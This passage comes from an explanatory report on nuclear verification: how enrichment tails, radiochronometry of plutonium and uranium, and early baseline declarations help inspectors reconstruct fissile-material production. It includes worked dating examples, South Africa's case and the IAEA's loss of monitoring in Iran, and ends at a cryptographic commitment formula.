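### What happens to the tails

Tails can outlast the plant that produced them, but their owners often have other uses for them, and re-enrichment is the most damaging to the evidence. Tails still contain some uranium-235, so enriching them again can be worthwhile if uranium is expensive enough or a plant has spare capacity. The new tails reflect both passes, and the evidence of the first pass alone is lost.

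According to Sharp, the United States re-enriched more than half of the relevant tails at its Paducah plant in Kentucky and substantial amounts from its other two enrichment plants. Operators often mixed tails from different sources first. Mixing hampers verification even without re-enrichment, because a blend of tails from HEU production and tails from reactor fuel production matches neither, and nobody can separate the two again.

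The American system was complicated to begin with, because Paducah supplied low-enriched uranium to the two plants that made most of the HEU, and some of Paducah's own feed had already been through a reactor. Sharp thinks analysts could make sense of the remaining tails only with detailed operating records, and doubts that those records exist. The extent of Russian re-enrichment is less clear. Russia appears to have about as many tails as the United States although the Soviet Union made more HEU, which suggests that Russia re-enriched even more of its tails than the United States did.

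Other tails have gone into armour-piercing ammunition. American demand for this use was close to 2,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, and Sharp estimates that up to 10% of the tails may have left the stockpile this way.

Chemical conversion causes a different kind of loss. Plants store tails as uranium hexafluoride, which is corrosive, and the United States has built two plants to turn its remaining half a million tonnes into a more stable oxide. Conversion doesn't change the uranium isotopes, so an analyst could still measure the uranium-234, but it is likely to disturb the decay products that show when the tails left the plant. Without dates, an inspector cannot match a container to a period in the plant's history, and Sharp thinks this would be "catastrophic" for verifying a programme that ran for decades and made many products. Sharp expected useful measurements of the American tails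 to be nearly impossible within 20 years, by the early 2030s.

Converting and re-enriching tails are both sensible, but Sharp advises measuring the tails first, ideally keeping samples, and not mixing tails from different periods. A sample of a few grams would preserve most of the information in a 12-tonne container, as long as the contents were well mixed and someone recorded where the sample came from.

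### South Africa's remeasured waste

Time does not always make the evidence worse. The uncertainty about South Africa's HEU was largest when inspectors first arrived, and it shrank because the tails were still available to measure.

The Y-Plant made HEU from 1978 until February 1990, with interruptions. It had technical problems, and *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) notes that the plant produced less weapon-grade uranium than planned and a considerable amount of HEU enriched below 90%. Its operators measured the enriched uranium precisely but left the tails in about 600 cylinders without weighing them or measuring their uranium-235 content accurately.

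Cochran used figures released by South Africa to show how much this mattered. The plant had left about 370,600 kg of tails, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456%, give or take 0.071 percentage points. Any uranium-235 that was not in the tails had to be in the product, so an error in one became an error in the other:

370,600 kg × 0.071% × 2 ≈ 526 kg

(The calculation includes the 2 because 0.071 is one standard deviation and the published uncertainty is two.) Cochran estimated that the HEU should have contained about 758 kg of uranium-235, so the uncertainty of 526 kg was more than two-thirds of the total. Cochran assumed that South Africa's crude design used 60 kg of HEU per bomb, which would make 526 kg enough for nearly ten bombs, compared with the six South Africa had declared.

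South Africa said the gap between the calculated and measured amounts was less than a fifth of 526 kg, which Cochran took to mean between 88 and 105 kg, enough for roughly two bombs. The government insisted that the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. Cochran pointed out that better measurements could just as easily make the gap larger, and that only South Africa knew whether it had hidden any HEU.

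IAEA teams made three major visits in 1993 and found South Africa's accounts generally consistent with its declaration, according to SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute. The tails, the depleted uranium left by enrichment, still had to be checked. South Africa eventually weighed and measured the cylinders and found more enriched uranium in the waste than inspectors had first calculated. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* recounts that this work took several years, and that inspectors stated the HEU was fully accounted for only after it was done.

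Remeasuring was worthwhile because establishing the average uranium-235 content to within 0.005 percentage points instead of 0.071 would cut the uncertainty from the tails from 526 kg to about 37 kg. This required only better measurements of material that the original operators had neglected. But South Africa still had its tails, and there were only about 370 tonnes of them. The United States has more than a thousand times as much awaiting conversion, and that half a million tonnes is only what was left after decades of re-enrichment.

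## Dating plutonium and uranium by radioactive decay

Plutonium and uranium contain evidence of their own past, because decay products build up inside them from the day a plant purifies them. Radiochronometry uses these decay products to date the material. An owner can lose logbooks, graphite, gaskets and tails and keep the fissile material, but this evidence stays with the material, and decades of storage degrade it surprisingly little. However, it only shows when someone last purified the material, and inspectors mostly need to know how much there was.

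### From a ratio of atoms to a date

Purification removes the decay products (the "daughters") and leaves the isotope that produces them (the "parent"). The parent then decays into new daughters at a known rate. A laboratory measures the ratio of daughter to parent atoms and calculates the time since purification.

Each isotope has a decay constant, λ, which is 0.693 divided by its half-life. If purification left P₀ parent atoms and no daughter atoms, the number of parent atoms left after t years is:

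P = P₀ × e^(−λP × t)

Daughter atoms appear at a rate of λP × P a year. If the daughter is radioactive too, they also disappear at a rate of λD × D a year, where D is the number present. Putting the two rates together gives:

D = P₀ × λP ÷ (λP − λD) × (e^(−λD × t) − e^(−λP × t))

Nobody knows P₀, but it cancels out when the second equation is divided by the first. Writing R for the measured ratio D ÷ P, and rearranging to find t:

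t = ln[1 + R × (λP − λD) ÷ λP] ÷ (λP − λD)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and t is the model age. *Radiochronometry Guidance* (Williams, Gaffney and Kristo, 2016), a manual from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, gives the same formula. The model date is the measurement date minus the model age.

A piece of American plutonium contained 4.182 atoms of americium-241 for each atom of plutonium-241 on 1 March 2016. The parent, plutonium-241, has a half-life of 14.33 years, so its decay constant λP is 0.04837 per year. The daughter, americium-241, has a half-life of 432.6 years, so λD is 0.00160 per year.

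t = ln[1 + 4.182 × 0.04677 ÷ 0.04837] ÷ 0.04677 ≈ 34.6 years

Counting back 34.6 years gives 25 July 1981, plus or minus 129 days. Factory records show that workers cast this piece on 24 August 1982, so the model date is 13 months too early. The error probably comes from the formula's assumptions rather than the measurement.

### Why the result is a maximum age

The formula gives the right age only if purification removed every daughter atom, no parent or daughter atoms have entered or left the material since, and the laboratory measured the ratio accurately.

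Purification never removes all of the daughter isotope. The leftover atoms are identical to those that form later, so they make the material appear older than it is. Contamination with the daughter has the same effect. If the measurement is accurate and none of the daughter has escaped, the model age therefore cannot be less than the true age. Williams and colleagues call it a maximum age for this reason. A model date of July 1981 means that the last purification took place in July 1981 or later.

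Some model dates are much better evidence than others. Suppose a state says it stopped making plutonium in 1980. A sample with a model date of 1975 is consistent with that claim, but also with plutonium that the state incompletely purified in 1983. A sample with a model date of 1990 is much harder to explain, because leftover decay products cannot make plutonium look younger. The state would have to show that it had repurified old material.

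A second parent and daughter can help show whether leftover daughter atoms are a problem. If both daughters give the same date, the simplest explanation is that the plant removed both almost completely on that date. Williams and colleagues give an invented example in which thorium dates a piece of uranium to April 2003 and protactinium dates it to October 1941. The later date is the one to use. Protactinium gives the 1941 date, when nothing happened, only because about 61 atoms of it for every billion atoms of uranium-235 were still in the uranium in 2003.

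### The plutonium clocks

Americium-241 and plutonium-241, the pair in the worked example, are usually the most useful for dating plutonium. Plutonium-241 makes up well under 1% of weapon-grade plutonium, but it decays quickly, so the ratio changes a lot every year. Americium left behind by purification therefore has a fairly small effect on the date. In freshly purified plutonium, it would have to equal about 5% of the plutonium-241 to make the material look a year older.

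The drawback is that the parent runs out. The table follows from the formula and the half-lives above.

| Years since purification | Plutonium-241 left | Americium-241 atoms per plutonium-241 atom | Error in the age if the ratio is 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.10 | 7 days |
| 14 | 51% | 0.96 | 38 days |
| 29 | 25% | 3.0 | 58 days |
| 57 | 6% | 13.8 | 73 days |

Plutonium can still be dated after 94% of its plutonium-241 has decayed. In old plutonium the ratio of daughter to parent keeps rising by nearly 5% a year, whatever the sample's age, so a 1% error in the ratio never shifts the date by much more than 11 weeks. Measuring the ratio to within 1% does get harder, because a laboratory needs eight times as much material after 57 years as after 14 to count the same number of plutonium-241 atoms. This hardly matters to an inspector with access to an ingot, since the measurements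 use only micrograms, but it could matter for a speck of dust. An error in the half-life also shifts the date more as the sample ages. Plutonium-241's half-life is uncertain by about 0.3%, which comes to two months after 57 years.

The other plutonium isotopes decay into uranium. Plutonium-239 becomes uranium-235, plutonium-240 becomes uranium-236 and plutonium-238 becomes uranium-234. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 (half-life 6,561 years) decay slowly enough to be usable for dating long after the plutonium-241 has decayed.

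However, they produce very little uranium. After 40 years there is only about one atom of uranium-235 for every 870 atoms of plutonium-239, and 29 leftover atoms of uranium-235 per million atoms of plutonium-239 are enough to add a year to the measured age. Uranium is also hard to keep out, because plutonium comes from uranium fuel and traces of natural uranium are almost everywhere, including in the laboratory, so ages based on uranium tend to be too old.

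Clean samples can still give accurate dates. *Plutonium age dating (production date measurement) by inductively coupled plasma mass spectrometry* describes a rapid method that uses uranium-235 and uranium-236 and is accurate to 1–2% on samples of less than a billionth of a gram. For 40-year-old plutonium, that is an error of about 5 to 10 months.

### Two pieces of American plutonium

In *A case study in plutonium radiochronometry using multiple isotope systems*, Gaffney, Wimpenny and colleagues (2018) tested these clocks against each other on two pieces of metal from storage at Livermore. Metal-1 came from the early 1960s, and Metal-2 is the piece in the worked example. They dated each piece with americium, the three uranium daughters and neptunium-237, which forms when americium-241 decays.

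Metal-1 gave dates from 20 January 1959 to 20 March 1960. The earliest and latest are 14 months apart, only slightly more than their errors of 223 and 174 days can explain. A plant had evidently removed the uranium, americium and neptunium together, probably by dissolving the plutonium and separating it chemically, as American plants usually did then. After 56 years, with less than 7% of the plutonium-241 left, the americium date still had an error of less than six months.

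Metal-2 was less tidy.

| Pair | Model date | Error (days) | Years before the actual casting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americium-241/plutonium-241 | 25 July 1981 | ±129 | 1.1 |
| Neptunium-237/plutonium-241 | 25 April 1979 | ±164 | 3.3 |
| Uranium-234/plutonium-238 | 3 June 1975 | ±350 | 7.2 |
| Uranium-236/plutonium-240 | 10 March 1975 | ±171 | 7.5 |
| Uranium-235/plutonium-239 | 2 November 1974 | ±146 | 7.8 |

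Gaffney and colleagues think the plutonium went through two kinds of purification. The uranium dates cluster around 1975, when a plant last removed the uranium chemically. Shortly before casting, workers treated the plutonium with molten salt, which removes americium but leaves most of the uranium and neptunium. American plants adopted this process to reduce workers' exposure to americium's gamma rays. In this case it left about 200 micrograms of americium in each gram of plutonium, enough to account for the 13-month error.

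Plants at that time also commonly melted several batches together when casting. The 1975 date is therefore an average, and the individual batches may have been years older or younger.

An inspector who knew nothing about Metal-2 could learn a lot from these five dates, but none is the date of casting or shows when the reactor made the plutonium. Interpreting them also took knowledge of how American plants worked in the early 1980s. The paper's account of how well molten salt separates the three elements is based partly on a personal communication from someone thanked for discussing production methods. An inspector in another country might not have anyone to ask about those methods.

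(The team tried a sixth pair, uranium-238 and plutonium-242. It put the age of Metal-1 at more than 170,000 years, because of roughly 70 micrograms of stray uranium per gram of plutonium.)

### The uranium clock

For HEU, laboratories mainly use uranium-234, the isotope that also helps to identify tails. It decays into thorium-230. Both have such long half-lives, about 245,600 and 75,600 years, that over a few decades the formula simplifies to R ≈ λP × t. After 40 years:

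R ≈ 0.693 ÷ 245,620 × 40 ≈ 0.000113

That is 113 atoms of thorium-230 for every million atoms of uranium-234. Uranium-234 makes up only about 1% of weapon-grade uranium, so there is roughly one thorium-230 atom per million uranium atoms. In natural uranium, the ratio is about six per billion.

Laboratories can measure tiny amounts of thorium-230 precisely if they have enough uranium. Williams and colleagues report a test sample with just over four thorium-230 atoms per million atoms of uranium-234. Its model age was 1.538 years, with an error of four and a half days.

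Radioactive decay can also date much older uranium. *Uranium from German Nuclear Power Projects of the 1940s* dates metal from Germany's wartime reactor research about 70 years after its manufacture. Mass spectrometry dated one of Werner Heisenberg's uranium cubes to September 1943, give or take six months, and a plate from an earlier experiment to August 1940, give or take about four months. This order matches the historical record, in which the researchers switched from layers of uranium to cubes. According to the paper, the date for uranium metal is the date of casting. Casting Metal-2, however, left the old uranium in the plutonium and did not reset its measured age, so an analyst has to know how each process affects each element.

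*Gamma spectrometry in the ITWG CMX-4 exercise*, a paper from an international laboratory exercise, describes how a gamma-ray detector outside the item can date old HEU without a sample. Thorium-230 emits no gamma rays that the detector can measure, but it decays into radium-226, whose short-lived decay products emit gamma rays that the detector can measure. In the first decades after purification, the amount of radium grows with the square of the age, so HEU purified 60 years ago has about nine times as much as HEU purified 20 years ago. The method works best on old, highly enriched uranium and less well on low-enriched uranium. A state might accept this method more readily than it would let inspectors take samples away.

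### Dating a single particle

Inspectors at an enrichment plant often have no ingot to test, so they wipe surfaces with cloths and look for uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a treaty banned new HEU production, inspectors who found HEU particles at an old plant would need to know whether they were made before or after the ban, because particles from decades of legal production could remain there. *Verification of a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2009) called the age of such particles the most direct confirmation that a state was complying, but noted that the particles were particularly difficult to analyse.

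Three years later, experts discussed the same problem at a meeting in Geneva. According to the summary in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 11 September 2012 from the Permanent Representatives* (2012), dating requires micrograms of material. A solid uranium oxide particle one micrometre across weighs about four trillionths of a gram, so one microgram would take more than 200,000 of them.

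The IAEA repeatedly asked for a way to date one particle at a time, according to *Utilizing Large Geometry Secondary Ion Mass Spectrometry for Age-Dating* (Szakal, Simons and colleagues, 2019). Szakal, Simons and colleagues developed a method at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A beam of oxygen ions knocks atoms off the particle, and the atoms are then sorted by mass and counted. The analysis uses up most of the particle. *Advances in age-dating of individual uranium particles* (Szakal, Simons and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of the method on materials 15 to 60 years old and on particles 0.6 to 6.8 micrometres across.

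The next test used much younger uranium. In *Uranium particle age dating, aggregation, and model age best estimators*, Groopman, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used particles made from a reference uranium with about 63% uranium-235. Chemists had removed its thorium on 1 September 2021, and the NIST team dated 91 of the particles over the next three and a half years.

The model ages correctly rose by one year per year, but they were consistently about 0.21 years too high, as if the purification had taken place in mid-June. The chemists had removed 99.3% of the thorium that had built up in the 32 years since the uranium's previous purification, and the remaining 0.7% caused the error. Multiplying the share of thorium left behind by the uranium's previous age gives an estimate of this kind of error. If a plant removed only 90% of the thorium from 30-year-old uranium, the new product would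 appear to be three years old.

Particles are hard to date mainly because they contain so few atoms to count. Groopman and colleagues assume in their simulations that the instrument detects about 4% of the atoms. At that rate, a solid oxide particle one micrometre across would give roughly the following results 40 years after purification.

| Uranium in the particle | Thorium-230 atoms present | Atoms detected | Error from counting alone |
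|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade HEU | 10,700 | 420 | ±2 years |
| Reactor fuel (4%) | 370 | 15 | ±10 years |
| Natural uranium | 60 | 2 | too large to be useful |

These are one-standard-deviation errors, so a cautious inspector would double them. Calibrating the instrument adds an error of about 3.5%, or 1.4 years at an age of 40, because thorium and uranium atoms do not ionize equally easily. Detector noise adds about 0.6 false counts per measurement, which is trivial for HEU but serious for natural uranium. A particle twice as wide has eight times as many atoms, which cuts the counting error to about a third.

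Younger particles have a larger percentage error but a smaller error in years. The same HEU particle at four years old would yield about 42 detected thorium atoms and an error of about seven months. Groopman and colleagues point out that a laboratory may therefore be able to tell two batches of particles apart today but not in a few decades.

A laboratory can reduce the error by adding up the counts from many particles, but only if they all came from the same batch. Otherwise it gets a precise average of several dates. Similar isotopic compositions are some evidence that particles came from the same batch, but deciding whether they did still requires judgement.

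Williamson, Groopman and Simons (2023), in *Dual Chronometer Measurements of Uranium Particles by LG-SIMS*, worked on adding a second clock, the decay of uranium-235 to protactinium-231. This decay produces even fewer atoms. The 40-year-old HEU particle in the table would contain about 350 protactinium atoms, and if the instrument detected the same 4%, it would count 14. With counts this low, one particle would provide only a weak check, though a few dozen would provide a reasonable one.

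### Reference materials and laboratory comparisons

Laboratories test their dating methods on reference materials whose purification dates are known. Several exist for uranium, but *Application of plutonium radiochronometry* (2022) reports that none had yet been certified for dating plutonium. It describes a blind test of a candidate material.

Laboratories had been using plutonium standards certified for purposes other than dating. In *Intercomparison of the Radio-Chronometric Ages of Plutonium-Certified Reference Materials*, four laboratories dated four such standards with americium and the three uranium daughters, and produced consensus values that others could use as a check. Laboratories that specialise in trace amounts had only slightly larger errors than those that handle bulk samples. Standards certified for age are still needed, according to the paper, presumably because the consensus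 values could be wrong if every laboratory made the same mistake.

Tests on materials with known purification dates also show that inaccurate measurements can produce wrong dates. *Preliminary insights into the feasibility of determining the purification date* (Zirakparvar, Manard and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified method, tried at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, that skips the chemical separation of thorium from uranium. The method dated one uranium standard in solution to May 1988, within weeks of its certified date. It dated another, purified at the end of 1957, to March 1961. A quicker version that used a laser on dried residue dated the 1988 standard to June 2004.

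Leftover thorium cannot explain these errors, because it makes uranium look too old and these dates are too young. The team describes the work as preliminary and suggests that the method could at least be used for screening. But the errors show that the model age is an upper limit on the true age only if the laboratory has done the analysis properly. An inspector who accused a state on the basis of the 2004 date would have been wrong by 16 years.

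The two American laboratories disagree on when the 1988 standard was purified. Zirakparvar and colleagues give 6 June 1988, while Groopman and colleagues, who made their particles from the same standard, give 6 June 1989. One of these is presumably a typing error. The best measurements of bulk uranium have errors of a few days, so a mistake in a recorded date can easily be the largest error in the result.

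Williams and colleagues recommend that laboratories always report the measured ratio, the date of measurement and the half-lives they used, so that others can recalculate the age if someone revises a half-life. The same information would let an inspector in 2060 check an age calculated in 2026 without a new sample.

### Limits from ageing, repurifying and blending

Few of these problems are caused by ageing. The plutonium-241 will eventually run out, with only about 0.1% left after 143 years, and the errors for single particles slowly grow, but thorium in a bulk sample gets easier to measure every year. Residues from poor purification and any stray uranium from the factory were there from the start, and would have caused the same difficulty for an inspector the next day. A fixed amount of leftover thorium matters less as the uranium ages, because a three-year error is too large to be useful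 for new material but tolerable for material that is 60 years old.

What owners do with the material matters more. If a plant made HEU in 1965 and someone dissolved and thoroughly purified it in 1995, its thorium can only date it to 1995. Enriching uranium again also resets the clock. Owners have a reason to purify ageing plutonium, because the americium that dates the metal also makes it more hazardous to handle. A state may therefore erase the americium dates of its oldest plutonium during routine warhead maintenance. If it purifies the plutonium with molten salt, the uranium dates may survive, as they did in Metal-2.

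Blending is harder to spot. Suppose a state melts together equal amounts of HEU purified in 1965 and 1985, without purifying the mixture, and a laboratory dates it in 2025. The thorium content will be the average of what builds up in 60 years and in 40 years, so the model date will be 1975, although no purification took place that year. The protactinium date will also be 1975 if the two batches had the same enrichment. Matching dates are usually good evidence of a real purification, but here they would be misleading.

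Plutonium is slightly better in this respect because its isotopes decay at very different rates. For an equal blend of plutonium from 1965 and 1985, the uranium-235 date would be 1975 and the americium date about two and a half years later. A good laboratory could detect that difference, though it might not be able to tell a blend from a batch with a little leftover uranium.

### What dating can still test

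Dating a sample does not show how much material there is. A gram from a one-kilogram stock and a gram from a ten-tonne stock can have the same model age. No one can date material they have not been shown, so the 100 kg of HEU in a tunnel can be neither dated nor weighed.

Dating is better for testing a claim about a particular batch, such as North Korea's 1992 statement that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. In 1992, a 1% error in the americium ratio would have meant an error of about a week in the date, so plutonium separated in 1989 would have stood out clearly. In 2026, the same measurement would be uncertain by about two months, which is still precise enough to distinguish one year from the next, as long as nobody has remelted or repurified the metal since.

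Inspectors could apply the same test to a whole declared stock by picking ingots at random and comparing their dates with the state's production figures. If a state said that its plant closed in 1990, an ingot with a model date of 1997 would need explaining. Repurification would explain it, but inspectors could then look for a record of the operation and for similar dates in other ingots from it. The test would not detect a state that had hidden a tenth of every batch, because the ingots it presented would all have the right dates.

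Dating can also help identify stray material. In 2004, workers recovered a bottle of plutonium from a waste trench at Hanford. *Nuclear Archeology in a Bottle* (2009) reports that the plutonium had been separated 64 ± 2.8 years earlier and traces it to the X-10 reactor in Oak Ridge. Historical documents supported this. Without the documents, an investigator might well have assumed that the plutonium came from Hanford.

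Dating is probably most useful for telling old HEU from new, the problem that prompted the work on particles. If a production ban took effect in 2030, inspectors might find HEU particles in 2035 in a plant whose operator says it last made HEU in 1990. Legal particles would be at least 45 years old and illegal ones no more than five, so one good particle could settle the matter even with an error of several years. It would be much harder in a state that kept making HEU until 2029, where inspectors might have to distinguish particles made a few months apart.

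Someone could try to make new HEU look older by adding thorium. Producers of reference particles can already do this to give the particles a chosen model age. A forger would also need to add protactinium in the right proportion for a second clock to show the same false age. Faking the age of particles that leak from a working plant would be difficult because thorium, unlike uranium, does not form a gas with fluorine and so does not travel through the pipes with the uranium.

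The more likely obstacle is that the state refuses the measurement. A laboratory that dates a particle also learns its isotopic composition, and at the Geneva meeting several participants expected nuclear-weapon states to object to revealing the composition of their HEU. One proposal was a sealed device that would analyse the sample and show only a green or red light. Inspectors would have to trust the device, and somebody would have to decide in advance how it should treat old HEU that the state had legally repurified after the ban, because that material would look new.

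## What an early baseline declaration preserves

An inspector who starts work decades after a plant has closed must rely on whatever evidence happens to survive. If the state makes its baseline declaration early, inspectors can test the figures while the logbooks, waste tanks and staff are still there, and can choose what to save before someone throws it away. An imperfect declaration is still useful if it is specific enough for evidence to contradict it.

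### What changes once a state has given figures

A state that has declared nothing can wait to see what inspectors find and then write a history that fits. Suppose it has instead declared 500 kg of plutonium, of which 120 kg came from one reactor between 1974 and 1978. It has to defend those numbers against evidence it may not know about, including evidence from methods not yet invented.

The same entry helps inspectors decide what to save. They can copy the refuelling logs for those five years, interview the people who ran that reactor, and sample its graphite before demolition. Without the declaration, they would have to ask the state to keep everything, and few owners would store kilometres of chart paper on the chance that someone might need a small part of it.

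A declaration that gives only a total is much less useful. Britain's first declaration, in 1998, was essentially one sentence in a defence review, which put the country's military stocks at 7.6 tonnes of plutonium and 21.9 tonnes of HEU. An inspector could hardly begin to check those figures. The American declarations, as Göttsche notes, list production by site and year, so an inspector could compare them with the graphite of particular reactors.

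An early baseline also limits how much material can be in doubt later. In a hypothetical case, a state makes 500 kg of plutonium and then stops. If inspectors establish the total to within 10%, 50 kg is uncertain. That is enough for 12 or 13 weapons at 4 kg each, the top of Göttsche's range for a moderately sophisticated device. If the state waits to declare until lost evidence has widened the error to 30%, 150 kg is uncertain, enough for 37 or 38 weapons. Because production had already stopped, the additional uncertainty, equivalent to 25 weapons, comes entirely from the delay.

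Both percentages are plausible. Fetter hoped to estimate production from a reactor's permanent structures with an error of about 10%, and the outside estimate of Pakistan's weapon plutonium has an error of about a third.

Suppose the same state continues to produce 20 kg a year for ten years after its baseline, under inspection, and inspectors measure the output to within 1%. That adds at most 2 kg to the 50 kg already in doubt. This holds only if inspectors maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where items are and what the state has made, kept with seals, cameras and visits. If they lose it, the baseline still describes the day it was made, but inspectors can no longer just add later production to it.

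### The declarations that safeguards already require

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to declare its nuclear material in an initial report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement with the IAEA takes effect. The report covers what the state holds at the end of that month. This is enough for a state that has never made fissile material, but for one with an old weapons programme it leaves out the production figures an inspector would most want.

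To check correctness, inspectors compare the report with each plant's accounts, confirm that the plant matches its declared design, and then count, weigh and sample the material. To check completeness, they look at everything else they can find out about the state, including its research. Göttsche points out that states have no legal obligation to detail their past activities, so the agency depends heavily on their goodwill. In the 1990s the agency faced this problem in Argentina, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Lithuania and Ukraine, as well as in North Korea and South Africa.

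South Africa opened its files, remeasured its waste, and showed inspectors records of the HEU components in its weapons. The IAEA could use these records and the material accounts to build confidence that no further warheads existed.

Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In practice, the agency only draws its "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use when the state has a protocol in place and the agency has dealt with every anomaly it has found.

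The IAEA's confidence in a state also grows as years of routine inspections pass without trouble. That record is reasonable evidence about what the state is doing now, but weak evidence about an old hidden stock, because material that nobody touches causes no anomalies.

### How the IAEA lost count of Iran's centrifuges

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran let inspectors monitor its uranium and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Inspectors continuously watched the equipment that made rotors (the tubes that spin inside a centrifuge) and bellows (the flexible joints that some rotors need). The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped implementing them altogether, along with its Additional Protocol.

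Inspectors watched the workshops because a state with unrecorded centrifuges could enrich uranium at a secret plant. By mid-2025 Iran's declared plants held 125 full-sized cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) with more than 20,000 machines. That is about 160 machines per cascade, so a couple of extra cascades would not need a very large building.

The loss looked reversible at first because Iran and the IAEA agreed in February 2021 to keep the agency's cameras running and store the recordings until inspectors could see them. But the Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a research group in Washington, describes a gap in the recordings from the Karaj workshop from June 2021 to January 2022. Iran then moved production of rotors and bellows to Isfahan, and the IAEA sealed the machines at Karaj and removed its cameras.

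In June 2022 Iran asked the agency to remove all the monitoring equipment it had installed under the deal. Inspectors took down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. From then on the IAEA's assessments became steadily gloomier:

- In June 2022 the IAEA (2022) warned that it could no longer be fully confident, even if Iran returned to the deal, that Iran had declared every centrifuge made since February 2021.
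- In September, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) set out what recovery would take. Iran would have to hand over all its records, and inspectors would have to check them, carry out extra inspections and confirm that the stored recordings were complete and accurate. Even then, "considerable challenges would remain".
- In November, the IAEA's next *Verification and monitoring* report (2022) said that a new baseline would take considerable time and be uncertain, and that the uncertainty would grow the longer the situation lasted.
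- By September 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and it "will not be possible to restore" it. The same was true of heavy water and of uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment.

The IAEA could still make a new baseline, and said so in November 2022. Inspectors would count the centrifuges Iran showed them and monitor production from that day. But they could not rule out that Iran had been producing at a very different rate during the gap, and they would have no independent figure for how many centrifuges there should be.

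A centrifuge workshop has no equivalent of a reactor's graphite core to help inspectors reconstruct a baseline. Purchases of carbon fibre and special steel might set a rough upper limit on the number of centrifuges built, if inspectors could trust the records.

### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

The agency's knowledge of Iran's uranium lasted four years longer, because inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants. They visited the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and a pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June.

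The IAEA used Iran's declarations, its own inspections and the plants' past performance to estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% uranium-235. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg. The remaining 8 kg is less than 2% of the 60% material, a far smaller gap than any method for reconstructing old production leaves.

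Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* quotes an IAEA yardstick by which the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The unverified 8 kg is about a fifth of the amount needed for one.

That figure for June 2025 is as reliable as it ever was, but nobody outside Iran can be sure how much of the uranium still exists or where it is. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had adopted "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that Iran promised to explain the measures in due time. Iran may have moved some of the uranium.

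The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and in early July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran declared the agreement terminated ten weeks later. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. By June 2026 the IAEA could not state the size, composition or location of the stock, or how many centrifuges Iran had.

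The agency's newest report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, describes much the same position. Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September, but the visit provided little information about the missing stock because Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. Six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

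The November report gives particular attention to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that the IAEA has never seen. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025. The agency arranged an inspection for the next day, which could have established a baseline, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later, the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is, what state it is in or whether it contains nuclear material.

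The IAEA says that it cannot restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, but that Iran must urgently help it re-establish its knowledge of the uranium. It probably treats the two differently because the uranium has a well-verified total for a known date. If Iran presented cylinders holding 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, inspectors could weigh and sample them, which would remove most of the doubt about the old stock. They would still have to consider whether Iran had enriched more since that date, perhaps with uncounted centrifuges.

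Verification would be harder if Iran made the plausible claim that the bombing had destroyed some of the uranium. A claimed loss of 10% would be 44 kg, enough for one weapon by the IAEA's measure, and inspectors might have to dig through a collapsed tunnel to check it.

### Preserving evidence that a state will not yet disclose

Iran's stored recordings were an attempt at a sealed archive, in which cameras record what happens but nobody views the recordings until political conditions allow inspectors to open them. A state that would refuse to hand over its logbooks today might agree to seal them, which would at least keep them from being thrown away in a routine office clear-out.

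A seal shows whether someone has opened a box, but it cannot protect the box. The IAEA stored the cameras and recordings from three workshops on site, at the Tehran Research Centre and at Isfahan. In June 2025, strikes hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. It is unclear whether the recordings survived. An encrypted copy in another country would have been safer, and Iran could not have destroyed it. If Iran had held the key, the host could not have read the copy, but Iran could still have lost the key or refused to give it up.

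For old paper records, a scan is a good second copy but a poor replacement, because the tests for forgery need the original pages.

Graphite plugs, gaskets and samples of tails can also be stored for later measurement, and they would reveal nothing until then. A state worried about secret analysis could keep them on its own territory under seals that neither side could replace alone. A duplicate set at another site would guard against fire or other accidents.

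Allied governments have done some of this, as in the American sampling at Trawsfynydd in Wales. Göttsche mentions another exercise between the United States and Britain in 2022. Such cooperation would be a bigger step for rivals.

#### Committing to a declaration without publishing it

A state can also fix its figures now and reveal them later by publishing a cryptographic commitment. The principle is the same as for the JEEP II file, whose hash lets anyone check that nobody has changed it, except that here the file itself stays secret:

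commitment = hash(declaration + random string)

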